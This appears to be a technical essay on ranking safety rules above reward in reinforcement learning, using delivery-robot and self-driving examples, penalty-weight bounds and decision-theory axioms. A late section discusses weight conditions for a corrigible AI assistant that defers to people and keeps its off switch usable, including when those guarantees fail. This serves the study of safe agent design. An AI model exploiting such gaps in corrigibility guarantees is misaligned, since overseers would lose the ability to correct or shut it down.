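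The theorem assumes discounting, so it doesn't cover the probability of a violation, which is an undiscounted cost. It also doesn't cover the safety-first objective that Shakerinava and colleagues propose, because they leave the safety entry undiscounted. For some undiscounted objectives, the theorem's conclusion fails. If the top objective is to deliver the parcel eventually, waiting one more step never lowers the chance of eventual delivery, so a robot could pick a best-rated action every time and still wait forever.

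The gap is harmless for a cost that the agent minimizes. If the robot always takes an action with the lowest future cost, its expected cost over the next $n$ steps plus the lowest cost attainable after that equals the minimum from its current state. The later cost can't be negative, so the expected cost over the first $n$ steps never exceeds that minimum, however large $n$ is. Step 1 therefore holds without a discount on cost, and discounting the reward is enough.

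Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a small grid in which an agent makes four moves. Each time it leaves a green, red or blue cell, it has a 0.1 chance of an unsafe outcome, so it stays safe with probability 0.9 if it leaves one such cell and 0.81 if it leaves two. Grey cells give reward. From the green cell, going right earns more reward but going left is safer, so the best policy goes left. From the red cell, both directions are equally safe, so the best policy goes right, where the reward is higher. The agent needs to track reward as well as safety in every cell, since the probability of safety alone doesn't determine the best move from the red one.

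### Several rules in order

A designer can rank any number of rules by repeating the narrowing step for each. Suppose the operator also records how often each route leads to a collision with a pedestrian:

| Route | Probability of a collision | Probability of a red-light violation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.003 | 0.010 | 4 |
| Middle | 0.001 | 0.011 | 9 |
| Short | 0.004 | 0.050 | 10 |

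No policy meets both a collision budget of 0.001 and a red-light budget of 0.010, but a ranking determines which rule takes priority. If collisions are ranked above red lights, the robot takes Middle and commits one more red-light violation per 1,000 deliveries. If red lights are ranked first, it takes Long and causes two more collisions per 1,000. The designer has to choose the order, but doesn't have to decide how many red-light violations are as bad as one collision.

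Swapping two neighbouring rules can change behaviour greatly. In Asimov's stories, a robot must obey human orders even at the risk of its own destruction, but Gábor and colleagues put self-defence before service to humans when they restate his laws. A robot built to their list would refuse an order to fetch a parcel from a burning building.

Extra levels can also fix a cost signal that counts only the first violation, which gives the robot no reason to stop at later red lights. The designer adds the expected number of violations as a middle objective. The robot then minimizes the probability of any violation first, the expected number second, and considers reward last. After a first violation, the middle objective still makes it stop at the next red light.

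### Priorities that depend on the state

A fixed order may not suit every situation. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, divide the states into groups and give each group its own ranking of objectives. Their example is a car that can drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. When the driver is attentive, the plan puts travel time first, with a small slack. When the driver is tired, it puts reducing the fatigue of manual driving first. On a street map of Boston, their algorithm sends an attentive driver along a more direct route and a tired one along a longer route that the car can drive itself. On maps of ten cities, planning took 1.08 to just over 4 times as long as it did with a single weighted score.

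These problems are harder than those with one ranking because the groups affect each other. The value of a road to an attentive driver depends on what the car will do if the driver gets tired on the way, and in those states the car follows a different ranking. Wray and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges under the extra assumption that the group with the largest remaining error settles first and then stays fixed. They also treat each group of states as a player in a game. The final policy is then a Nash equilibrium, which means that no group can do better by its own ranking, within the slack, by changing only its own actions.

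This is weaker than the guarantee for a single ranking, and a safety rule can lose its precedence as a result. Suppose a designer ranks safety first at crossings and reward first on the pavement, where no red-light violation can occur. The robot chooses its route on the pavement, so it chooses Short. It then obeys the signals at the crossings as well as it can, but still commits 50 violations per 1,000 deliveries. Safety keeps strict precedence only if it ranks first in every state where the robot's choice affects later violations.

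### Rules left unranked

With many rules, ranking them all is a burden, and some pairs may have no obviously right order. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy handled this. Each rule assigns a number to every possible outcome, zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between some of them. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, $x$ violates some higher-ranked rule less than $y$ does. When the rules are ranked in a single line, this is the lexicographic order.

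A rulebook ranks outcomes, whereas a lexicographic MDP ranks policies by their expected costs. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind a double line, then under both, a car should cross the line to avoid a certain crash. But a rulebook's ranking alone doesn't determine whether the car should cross to avoid a 1% chance of a crash. In a lexicographic MDP it should, because crossing lowers the expected number of collisions.

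In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes |
| b | no | no | yes |
| c | no | yes | no |
| d (longer than c) | no | yes | no |

Not getting blocked ranks highest and keeping the path short ranks lowest. The rules on lane keeping and clearance lie in between, with no order between them. Path a then loses to all the others, and c beats d because it is shorter, but b is not comparable with either c or d. This differs from a tie, because if b tied with both c and d, then c and d would have to tie with each other. The nested-set method relies on ties, so it doesn't carry over directly. No other path beats b or c, and the manufacturer may build either behaviour. When the company put lane keeping first, its test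 car squeezed past within its lane, and when it put clearance first, the car crossed the boundary.

The rule against getting blocked ranks above lane keeping, even though it is more like a task goal than a traffic rule. If it ranked lower, the car would wait indefinitely behind a parked van, much as the safety-first robot stays at its depot.

Censi and colleagues report about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production code and estimate that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups. A designer may merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In one test, the company merged the penalties for changing lanes near a junction and for turning sharply, and the car's path depended on the weight. A large rulebook therefore keeps strict precedence between groups but allows trade-offs among the rules merged within a group.

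Censi and colleagues prove that ranking an unranked pair of rules, merging rules of equal rank or adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook never reverses an existing strict preference, but adding a rule higher up can. A regulator can therefore fix the top of the order and leave manufacturers to fill in the rest.

Ranking the most important rules can involve hard choices. In another test, two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. Braking was limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, so the car needed almost 13 metres to stop. With a single collision rule based on impact speed, the car swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When the company ranked collisions that would be the car's fault above collisions caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and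 hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. Someone who cares more about injuries than about blame would reverse that order. Censi and colleagues argue that safety and liability priorities should be set by national or global regulation after public debate, not by engineers.

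## Whether one reward with a large penalty can replace the ranking

A ranked agent keeps expected cost and expected reward separate and compares policies on cost first. Most reinforcement learning uses a single number. The usual justification is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one reward signal. If that were true of safety rules, a designer could subtract a large enough penalty for each violation and train the agent as usual. Such a penalty exists for some environments, but a single reward cannot represent a strictly ranked safety rule in general.

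### Four axioms for a single number

Decision theory describes a risky choice as a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes with a probability for each. An operator of delivery robots might compare lotteries over three outcomes: a fast delivery without a violation (Fast), a slow delivery without one (Slow), and a delivery in which the robot crosses on red (Broken). In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when one number per outcome, its utility, can represent a person's preferences, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This is possible exactly when the preferences satisfy four axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain with an apple, a banana and chocolate:

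- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries. They may like an apple and a banana equally, but they can't have no view.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
- Continuity: if someone ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above chocolate, some coin weight makes a flip between apple and chocolate exactly as good as a certain banana.

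The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues violate Completeness whenever they leave two rules unranked. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem only gives a utility for a whole run. To get a reward for each step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which fixes how much a preference between two futures shrinks when the same event comes before both. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward function's expected discounted sum ranks the options in the same order.

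Strict precedence breaks Continuity. The operator prefers Fast to Slow and Slow to Broken, so Continuity requires a probability $\alpha$ at which a lottery that gives Fast with probability $\alpha$ and Broken otherwise is as good as Slow. No such $\alpha$ exists. At $\alpha = 1$ the lottery always gives Fast, which is better than Slow. At any lower $\alpha$ the lottery is worse than Slow because it carries an avoidable chance of a violation.

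Putting numbers on the outcomes shows what goes wrong. Let Fast have a utility of 10, Slow 4 and Broken $-K$. An agent that maximizes expected utility accepts a chance $\varepsilon$ of Broken for the sake of Fast whenever

$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 10-\varepsilon K>4,\quad\text{that is,}\quad \varepsilon<\frac{6}{10+K}.$$

With $K$ at one million, the agent still accepts almost six violations per million deliveries to be faster. A larger $K$ lowers that rate but never makes it zero.

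### Utilities as ranked vectors

Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem drops Continuity. As Shakerinava and colleagues state it, preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence exactly when they can be represented by giving each outcome a list of numbers as its utility and comparing expected utilities lexicographically. If Continuity also holds, one number per outcome is enough. The entries are not unique, because adding any multiple of a higher-ranked entry to a lower one never changes a choice. For example, a designer could subtract 1,000 times the cost from the reward entry of an agent that ranks cost above reward, and the agent would behave the same, since the reward entry only matters between policies with equal cost.

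No score, even a nonlinear one, can combine violation probability and reward into one number that preserves the ranking. For each violation probability between 0 and 1, the score would have to give a low-reward lottery and a high-reward lottery different values, with an interval between them. The intervals for different probabilities could not overlap, because any difference in safety has to outweigh every difference in reward. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contains, which is impossible because there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

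Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. Shakerinava and colleagues fix it at two with an axiom they call Safety First. They assume one outcome, $o^\dagger$, that is infinitely bad. For all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and every $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger+(1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q,$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". Any chance of the disaster, mixed with the best safe lottery, is worse than the worst safe lottery. If Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, and these are not all equally good, the preferences have a two-part utility:

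$$u(o)=\begin{cases}(0,\;u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe}\\ (-1,\;0) & \text{if } o \text{ is as bad as } o^\dagger\end{cases}$$

Here $u'$ is an ordinary utility over safe outcomes. The expected value of the first entry is the probability of safety minus 1, and that of the second is the probability of safety times the expected reward given safety. The second entry only decides between equally safe lotteries, so it ranks them by expected reward given safety.

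For runs made of many steps, the same paper derives a rule that adds an event $e$ to the front of a future $\tau$. If $e$ doesn't end the run, the first entry stays as it was, and the second becomes

$$u_2(e\cdot\tau)=\big(1+u_1(\tau)\big)\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau).$$

The factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. Suppose a robot earns 2 now, and with probability 0.9 the rest of its run is safe and earns 5. Without discounting, the second entry is $0.9\times 2+0.9\times 5=6.3$. The 2 it has already earned is multiplied by 0.9 because it counts only if the rest of the run is safe.

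This differs slightly from ranking expected cost above total expected reward. Suppose two routes each lead to a violation in 1% of deliveries. The first earns 6 every time. The second earns 5.95 on clean deliveries and 20 when the robot breaks the rule, for an average of about 6.09. A ranking that counts all reward favors the second route. The two-part utility favors the first, at 5.94 against 5.89, because it excludes reward from runs that break the rule. The utility also treats every unsafe outcome as equally bad and, like a cost that counts only the first violation, ignores everything after the first unsafe event.

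### Which axioms a budget breaks

A ranking gives up only Continuity. A budget also violates Independence, a result that Shakerinava and colleagues take from Bowling and colleagues, and the delivery routes show how. Suppose the budget is 0.02, and a coin may keep the robot at the depot, where it earns nothing and breaks no rule:

| Option | Expected cost | Within the budget? | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
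| Short | 0.050 | no | 10 |
| Middle | 0.011 | yes | 9 |
| 80% depot, 20% Short | 0.010 | yes | 2 |
| 80% depot, 20% Middle | 0.0022 | yes | 1.8 |

Under the budget, Middle is better than Short when the robot is certain to go out, but Short is better when a coin toss first gives it an 80% chance of staying at the depot. This reversal violates independence, because the chance of staying is the same for both routes. It also recreates the conflict in Haviv's example, because the best plan before the toss is to take Short, but once the coin has sent the robot out, the budget favours Middle. Under a ranking, Middle beats Short with or without the coin, because the toss shrinks the difference in cost to a fifth but can't change its sign.

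A budget also violates Continuity, at its limit. Suppose Middle is mixed with a route that always breaks the rule and earns 10. If that route's share is below about 0.9%, the mixture stays within the budget and earns at least 9, so it ranks above Long. Beyond that share, it exceeds the budget and ranks below Long, so no share makes the two tie.

Giving up Continuity also has a drawback, which appears when the robot can stay at the depot. An operator who sends it out on Long instead accepts 0.010 expected violations for a reward of 4. If the operator trades reward against violations at one fixed rate, a violation can then count for at most 400 units of reward. But at 400 per violation, Middle scores $9-4.4=4.6$ and Long scores 0. No rate makes Long the best of the four options, and above about 818 the robot should stay at the depot. An operator who chooses Long therefore can't be weighing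 violations against reward at a fixed rate.

A defender of strict precedence can answer that the duty to deliver is a ranked objective, not part of the reward. This is consistent, but it means the operator must accept any number of unavoidable violations in order to deliver. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where objectives can't be traded off, which may be less common in practice.

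### How large the penalty has to be

The axioms concern preferences over every conceivable lottery, whereas a robot in one city only faces the lotteries its streets offer. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. The penalty weight $\lambda$, here a number the designer fixes and not one that training adjusts as in the Lagrangian method, must then make the score $J_R-\lambda J_C$ highest for the policy that the ranking selects. Call that policy $\pi^*$. Every policy $\pi$ with a higher cost must score lower, which requires

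$$\lambda>\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi^*)}{J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi^*)}.$$

Policies that tie with $\pi^*$ on cost pay the same penalty, so $\pi^*$ already beats or matches them on reward.

For the delivery routes, these are the thresholds from the Lagrangian example, about 25.6 for Middle to beat Short and 5,000 for Long to beat Middle. If Middle's violation probability were 0.0101 instead of 0.011, the gap between it and Long's would be ten times smaller, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 50,000, because this gap is the threshold's denominator. The closer a riskier policy's violation probability is to the safest policy's, the larger the penalty needed to separate them, even though less harm is at stake.

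A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the largest of these ratios is finite and some $\lambda$ exceeds it. But no $\lambda$ works for every environment. If $\lambda$ is one million, a route that earns 5 more than Long with four extra violations per million deliveries will beat Long. A fixed $\lambda$ can also fail for a robot that never leaves its city, because a change in signal timing can narrow the gap in violation rates between two routes, and a higher delivery fee can widen the gap in reward. Either change can push the required $\lambda$ above the one the designer chose.

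When the options form a continuous range, there may be no penalty weight large enough to reproduce the ranking, even if the environment is known. Suppose the robot can exceed its most cautious speed by any amount $x$, which raises its reward to $4+x$ and its violation probability to $0.010+x^2$. Under the ranking, the best choice is $x=0$. The penalised score with weight $\lambda$ is highest at $x=1/(2\lambda)$, which is above zero for every finite $\lambda$.

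### Sizing the penalty from the environment

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculate a sufficient penalty from two properties of the environment. They assume that every run ends either in a safe final state or in an unsafe one, and that the agent doesn't discount reward. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end. The controllability $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of policies, the paper takes the largest difference in their chance of ending safely from any state, and $C$ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. If the reward per step lies between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be just below

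$$\bar R_{\min}=\min\Big\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

The numerator is the most reward that could be at stake over a run, and $C$ corresponds to the smallest gap in safety. The paper's example is a chain of four states in which each step gives a reward of $-1$, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. If entering the unsafe state is penalized no more than any other step, the best policy is to enter it immediately, because that ends the run sooner. With deterministic moves, $D=2$ and $C=1$, so a penalty above 2 makes the agent walk to the goal. A parameter $p$ adds randomness and reduces $C$ to $1-2p$. As $p$ approaches 0.5, the agent's choices stop mattering and the formula's penalty grows without limit.

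The delivery routes fit the formula if a violation ends the run and each delivery counts as a single step. The rewards range from 4 to 10 and the smallest gap in safety is 0.001, so the formula gives 6,000. That is more than the 5,000 needed, because the formula allows for the worst case, in which the safest policy has the lowest reward and the next safest has the highest. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any penalty smaller than the formula's makes the best policy unsafe. This is false for these routes, where a penalty of 5,500 is enough. Adding Canal, which is exactly as safe as Long, makes $C$ zero and the formula undefined, although a penalty above 5,000 still works. The formula therefore has to count equally safe policies as one.

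To use the formula, a designer needs the chance of a safe ending and the expected duration for every policy from every state, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues call difficult to estimate from experience. Their practical algorithm instead uses the agent's own value estimates, setting the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest values seen so far. This treats $C$ as 1. The researchers expect accidents to lower the value estimates and so raise the penalty over time. On the delivery routes, the penalty would hardly rise this way, because violations are rare and the estimates stay positive. It would settle near 10, and the robot would then take Short, the most dangerous route, because it scores 9.5, against about 8.9 for Middle and 3.9 for Long.

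In the paper's own tests on a simulated navigation task, where any collision ended the episode, two methods with a cost budget of zero still failed often. The algorithm's learned penalty led to far fewer failures but also less reward. In a small grid with lava, the researchers compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties gave unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning.

The delivery routes show one reason for the slower learning. If the robot scores each route by averaging penalised returns, a penalty of 6,000 and a violation in 1% of deliveries give the return on a single delivery a standard deviation of about 600. Canal earns 2 more than Long and is equally safe, but the robot would need roughly 700,000 deliveries on each route before the gap between their scores reached two standard errors. At a penalty of 50,000 it would need about 50 million. A robot that recorded reward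 separately would see the difference after one delivery on each route if each route's reward were steady. Even with separate records, though, it would need about 83,000 deliveries on each route to distinguish a violation rate of 0.010 from 0.011 by the same two-standard-error test, whatever the penalty.

Delay enlarges the penalty further when the agent discounts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, from 2022, considers environments without randomness and makes unsafe states permanent, with a reward of $-C$ at every step. (This $C$ is the penalty, not the controllability.) *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves that the best policy always takes safe actions if

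$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

The formula covers an agent that collects the top reward for $H^*$ steps between an unsafe action and the disaster. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a delay of 100 steps requires a penalty of about 1.7 per step, and a delay of 1,000 steps requires about 23,000. The designer has to know the longest possible delay, because underestimating it by a few hundred steps makes the penalty many times too small.

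### Searching for the weight

If the designer has a complete model of a finite environment, a program can search for the weight. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) splits an agent's ethical objective into a penalty for breaking norms and a reward for praiseworthy acts. It looks for one weight on both that makes every optimal policy ethical and, among ethical policies, as rewarding as possible. Such a weight exists because each unethical deterministic policy scores below some ethical one once the weight is large enough. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the largest weight needed for any of them works for all.

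The proof assumes that at least one policy keeps every norm and is also as praiseworthy as possible. That assumption fails for the delivery routes, because every route sometimes breaks the traffic rule. The elimination argument still works if it requires the fewest violations any policy can achieve instead of zero.

The search computes part of the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for some weight. All three delivery routes belong to it, and the program would return a weight just above 5,000, where Long becomes the best route. By then it has already found the policy that the ranking selects. The weight is still useful for training a separate agent with standard software, but it adds no safety information to what the program already had from the model.

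The answer also depends on the states from which the agent must behave ethically. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) ran the search on a simulated moral dilemma with penalties for pushing and rewards for rescuing. The required weight was 0.53 when every run began in the same initial state, and 3.56 when the agent had to behave ethically from every state. If a designer tunes the weight only for the usual starting state, the agent may behave badly when an unusual event puts it in another state. A ranking avoids this because one policy is best from every starting state.

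The weights grow much faster when there are several ranked rules. Suppose the smallest gap in violation probability is 0.001 at every level, and that probability can be as high as 1. The lowest rule needs a weight of 1,000 times the range of the reward. The next rule has to outweigh both the reward and the penalty below it, so its weight must be about 1,000 times larger again. With six rules, the top weight is around $10^{18}$ times the reward range. A standard 64-bit number has only about 16 significant digits, so the reward would be lost in rounding. The dozen ranked groups that Censi and colleagues expected for one jurisdiction would need a far larger weight. These weights are for the worst case, which may never arise in a given environment. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to an ordered list of values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably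 incentivising alignment with value systems*. Their agent behaves differently depending on how the designer orders safety, achievement and comfort, and they measure how much more computation is needed as the number of values grows.

### Separated weights for a corrigible assistant

If each safety signal changes by a fixed amount when the agent misbehaves, moderate weights are enough. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses this for an AI assistant that should be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. In a one-round game the assistant can act at once, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Nayebi adds up five scores with decreasing weights $\alpha_1>\dots>\alpha_5>0$. They measure deference to the person, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact on the world and success at the task.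 The weights must satisfy

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

$B$ is the largest size the task score can have, and $c_{\min}$ is the mildest nonzero impact penalty. The proof of the first condition replaces any move other than waiting with waiting. This raises the deference score from $-1$ to $+1$, which adds $2\alpha_1$ to the combined reward, and lowers the contribution of the other scores by at most $2\alpha_3+\alpha_4+2B\alpha_5$. With $B=10$, $|c_{\min}|=0.01$ and $\alpha_5=1$, the impact weight must exceed 2,000, the truthfulness weight must exceed the impact weight, and the deference weight must exceed about 3,010. The deference weight can be this low because a forbidden move changes the deference score by 2 with certainty, whereas the delivery routes differ in safety by only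 0.001.

A designer has to bound the task score and find the mildest impact penalty before choosing the weights. Errors in the learned scores also matter more when the weights are large. Nayebi proves that the chance of failure in one round is at most

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\Big),$$

where the $\Delta$s are the margins by which the weights satisfy the three conditions, up to a constant factor, and $\varepsilon$ is the planner's error plus four times the error in the weighted total. Take weights of 8,000 for deference, 5,000 for truthfulness and 4,000 for impact. The impact margin $\Delta_3$ is then $0.01\times 4{,}000-20=20$. An error of 0.001 in the deference score alone puts the total off by 8, so $\varepsilon$ is 32 and the bound exceeds 1. It then guarantees nothing, although the true failure rate may be much lower.

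Over many rounds, a weighted sum lets later scores compensate for a violation now, and those later scores include the heavily weighted safety ones. Nayebi's proof therefore requires each margin to exceed

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5\big).$$

Raising the deference weight $\alpha_1$ by 1 raises the first margin by 2 and raises $\varepsilon_0$ by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is one half or more, $\varepsilon_0$ grows at least as much as the margin, so no deference weight is large enough. The impact condition is stricter. With $|c_{\min}|=0.01$, increasing the impact weight helps only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.005, and an agent with so small a discount factor gives almost no weight to the next step.

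For larger discount factors, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards (capping their size), but it is hard to see how a uniform cap could meet the condition. If every step's total lies between $-b$ and $b$, a single step can gain at most $2b$, but at $\gamma=\tfrac12$ the later steps together could already lose $2b$. Later rewards would need a tighter cap than the current reward. The proof's condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so violating it doesn't show that the assistant would misbehave.

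### Compressing the agent's own values

A penalty works whatever the probabilities if the designer can already sort actions into permitted and forbidden ones and the agent's values have a known bound. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) studies a simulated agent that can fetch water for thirsty people or work on its own task. Serving a request earns a reward of 3. With a penalty of $c$ for letting a request lapse, the agent neglects people once the reward for its own task exceeds $3+c$, so a penalty of 1,000 fails above 1,003. Multiplying the value of harmful actions by a small factor only raises the reward at which the agent fails. With a factor of one in a million, a single reward of 34 million still overcomes it.

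Balogh's proposition states the general condition for a rule that adjusts the agent's values before it picks the action with the highest score. The agent always picks a permitted action exactly when no score that a forbidden action can get reaches any score that the best permitted action can get. If the agent's own values always lie between $-M$ and $M$, a fixed penalty on forbidden actions works exactly when it exceeds $2M$. If the values have no bound and the rule leaves permitted ones unchanged, only a penalty of minus infinity works, which is a veto. Another option is to compress every value into a fixed range:

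$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}1+\sigma(t) & \text{if the action is permitted}\\ \sigma(t) & \text{if it is forbidden}\end{cases}\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Permitted actions score between 1 and 2 and forbidden ones between 0 and 1, however large the agent's own value $t$ becomes. The order within each group stays the same. The designer doesn't need a bound on reward, but needs a correct list of permitted actions in every state.

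For a rule about risk, most of the difficulty is in deciding which actions belong on that list. Balogh's agent grades an action by the worst outcome that could follow it. A van could force a violation on any of the three delivery routes, so all three get the same grade and are permitted, and the robot picks Short because it has the highest reward. The list has to be based on violation probabilities instead, as in the ranked method, which deletes every action whose future cost is above the lowest attainable.

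The compression also fails when used as a reward. Suppose a delivery scores $1+\sigma(\text{reward})$ if clean and $\sigma(\text{reward})$ if it includes a violation, and the agent maximizes the average. Long scores about 1.972 and Middle about 1.989, so the robot takes Middle. An average of single numbers always satisfies Continuity, even if the numbers are compressed first.

Balogh notes that training signals and action probabilities can differ from those under a veto even when the best action is the same. Many learning agents choose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. With one permitted and one forbidden action, whose scores differ by less than 2, such an agent takes the forbidden action more than 11.9% of the time. The compression also shrinks differences in reward. Own values of 9 and 10 end up less than 0.0001 apart, so the agent gets almost no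 signal about which permitted action is better. At own values beyond about 40 in either direction, a 64-bit computer rounds both the worst permitted score and the best forbidden score to exactly 1, so the two actions tie and the guarantee fails.

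## What thresholds and slack let back in

Ranking safety above reward removes the need for a penalty weight, but reward then decides only between policies whose expected costs are exactly equal, and such ties are rare on real streets. Designers therefore often add a tolerance that lets the agent ignore small differences in safety. Depending on how they define it, the tolerance can bring back much of the behaviour that made them avoid a budget.

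### Differences too small to matter or to measure

Ties occur late in a delivery, once the robot has no more roads to cross. Earlier in the trip, almost any action changes when the robot reaches the next crossing, and so changes the chance that the signal will change while it is on the road. Suppose that keeping to the left side of a pavement prevents one violation per billion deliveries and adds ten minutes to each delivery. A robot that ranks safety strictly first will keep left. In Shakerinava and colleagues' account, a lexicographic objective assumes exactly this, that an infinitesimal gain in the first objective is worth more than a large gain in the second. Wray and colleagues call the strict order too rigid because it forbids taking a minimal risk for a large saving.

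Estimating the violation probabilities from data makes the problem worse. Long and Canal have the same violation probability, 0.010, but earn 4 and 6. Suppose an operator who doesn't know the true probabilities runs 10,000 test deliveries on each route and counts about 100 violations on each. The two counts match exactly in only about 3% of such trials. In the rest, the ranking selects the route with the lower count, so the robot ends up on Long almost half the time. There it earns a third less than on Canal and is no safer. More data does not help, because exact matches become rarer as the counts grow. With a million deliveries on each route, the counts would match in about 3 trials out of 1,000.

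### The same objection in moral philosophy

Absolute moral rules, such as a ban on killing an innocent person whatever the benefits, face the same problem. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that such rules go wrong when the outcome of an act is uncertain. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extended the criticism to every theory that gives some reasons infinitely more weight than others. He argues that when the probability that such a reason applies is neither zero nor one, these theories risk becoming irrelevant to decisions or absurdly demanding, or permitting each of two actions but forbidding them together.

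If the delivery robot's rule "never cross on red" covers only actions that are certain to break it, the rule has no effect on the choice of route, since no route makes a violation certain. If it covers any action that raises the chance of a violation, the robot must keep to the slow side of the pavement. If it covers only actions that raise the chance by more than 0.001, the robot may take two shortcuts that each add 0.0008, deciding on them one at a time, but it may not adopt a single plan to take both, because that plan adds 0.0016.

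Defenders of absolute rules have several answers. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations if they use neglected tools from decision theory. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, separates several theories that the debate had conflated and proves possibility and impossibility results for them, so the objection may not apply equally to every absolute rule. Another answer is to rank utilities but ignore very small, or *de minimis*, risks.

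A *de minimis* risk is a tolerance. Applying the limit to the whole trip rather than to each shortcut avoids Huemer's paradox, because the robot then has only one total to check. Engineers face the same choice when they decide whether to apply a tolerance to whole policies or to single actions.

### Thresholds as budgets with a fallback

A threshold, like the one Gábor and colleagues set for their hungry ass, is a fixed level of an objective beyond which further improvement no longer counts. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define the comparison formally by clipping every objective except the last at its threshold before comparing. For a cost, which the agent wants to keep low, a threshold $h$ gives the following ranked problem:

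$$\text{first minimize }\max\big(J_C(\pi),\,h\big),\quad\text{then maximize }J_R(\pi)$$

If some policy can meet the threshold $h$, every policy with a cost of $h$ or less scores exactly $h$ on the first objective, so these policies tie and the robot picks the one that earns the most reward. This is the constrained MDP with $d=h$. With a threshold of 0.02, the robot mixes Middle and Short exactly as it does under a budget of 0.02. An attainable threshold therefore permits the same avoidable violations as a budget. LexiSafe ranks safety in this weaker sense.

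The two formulations differ when no policy can reach the limit. With $h=0.005$, clipping changes nothing because every route has a cost above 0.005, so the robot minimizes its cost and takes Long. A budget of 0.005 permits no policy.

A designer who uses a threshold can also keep the robot from ignoring safety below the limit. With a budget of 0.05, the robot was indifferent between Short and the safer Park. In a ranked list, if the designer enters the cost again below the reward, this time without clipping, the robot takes Park.

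With several rules, a tolerance on the top rule benefits the next rule before it benefits the reward. With collisions ranked above red lights and no tolerance, the robot takes Middle, which causes two fewer collisions per 1,000 deliveries than Long and one more red-light violation. If the operator accepts up to 2 collisions per 1,000 deliveries, the robot uses the allowance to reduce red-light violations, even if the operator expected more reward. It takes Long half the time, which raises collisions from 1 to 2 per 1,000 deliveries, lowers red-light violations from 11 to 10.5, and cuts the reward from 9 to 6.5.

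Hardly anyone would accept a collision to avoid half a red-light violation. The operator can prevent this trade by giving the red-light rule an attainable threshold, such as 0.011. Middle then satisfies both rules, and the robot takes it every time. So a designer who loosens one rule has to check the thresholds of all the rules below it.

### Slack as a moving budget

Slack measures the tolerance from the best attainable value and not from a fixed level. If $d^*$ is the lowest expected cost any policy can reach, a slack of $\delta$ keeps these policies in the running:

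$$\Pi_1^{\delta}=\big\{\pi : J_C(\pi)\le d^*+\delta\big\}$$

The robot then maximizes reward within this set. Skalse and colleagues define approximately optimal policies in the same way, with a separate allowance for each objective except the lowest-ranked one.

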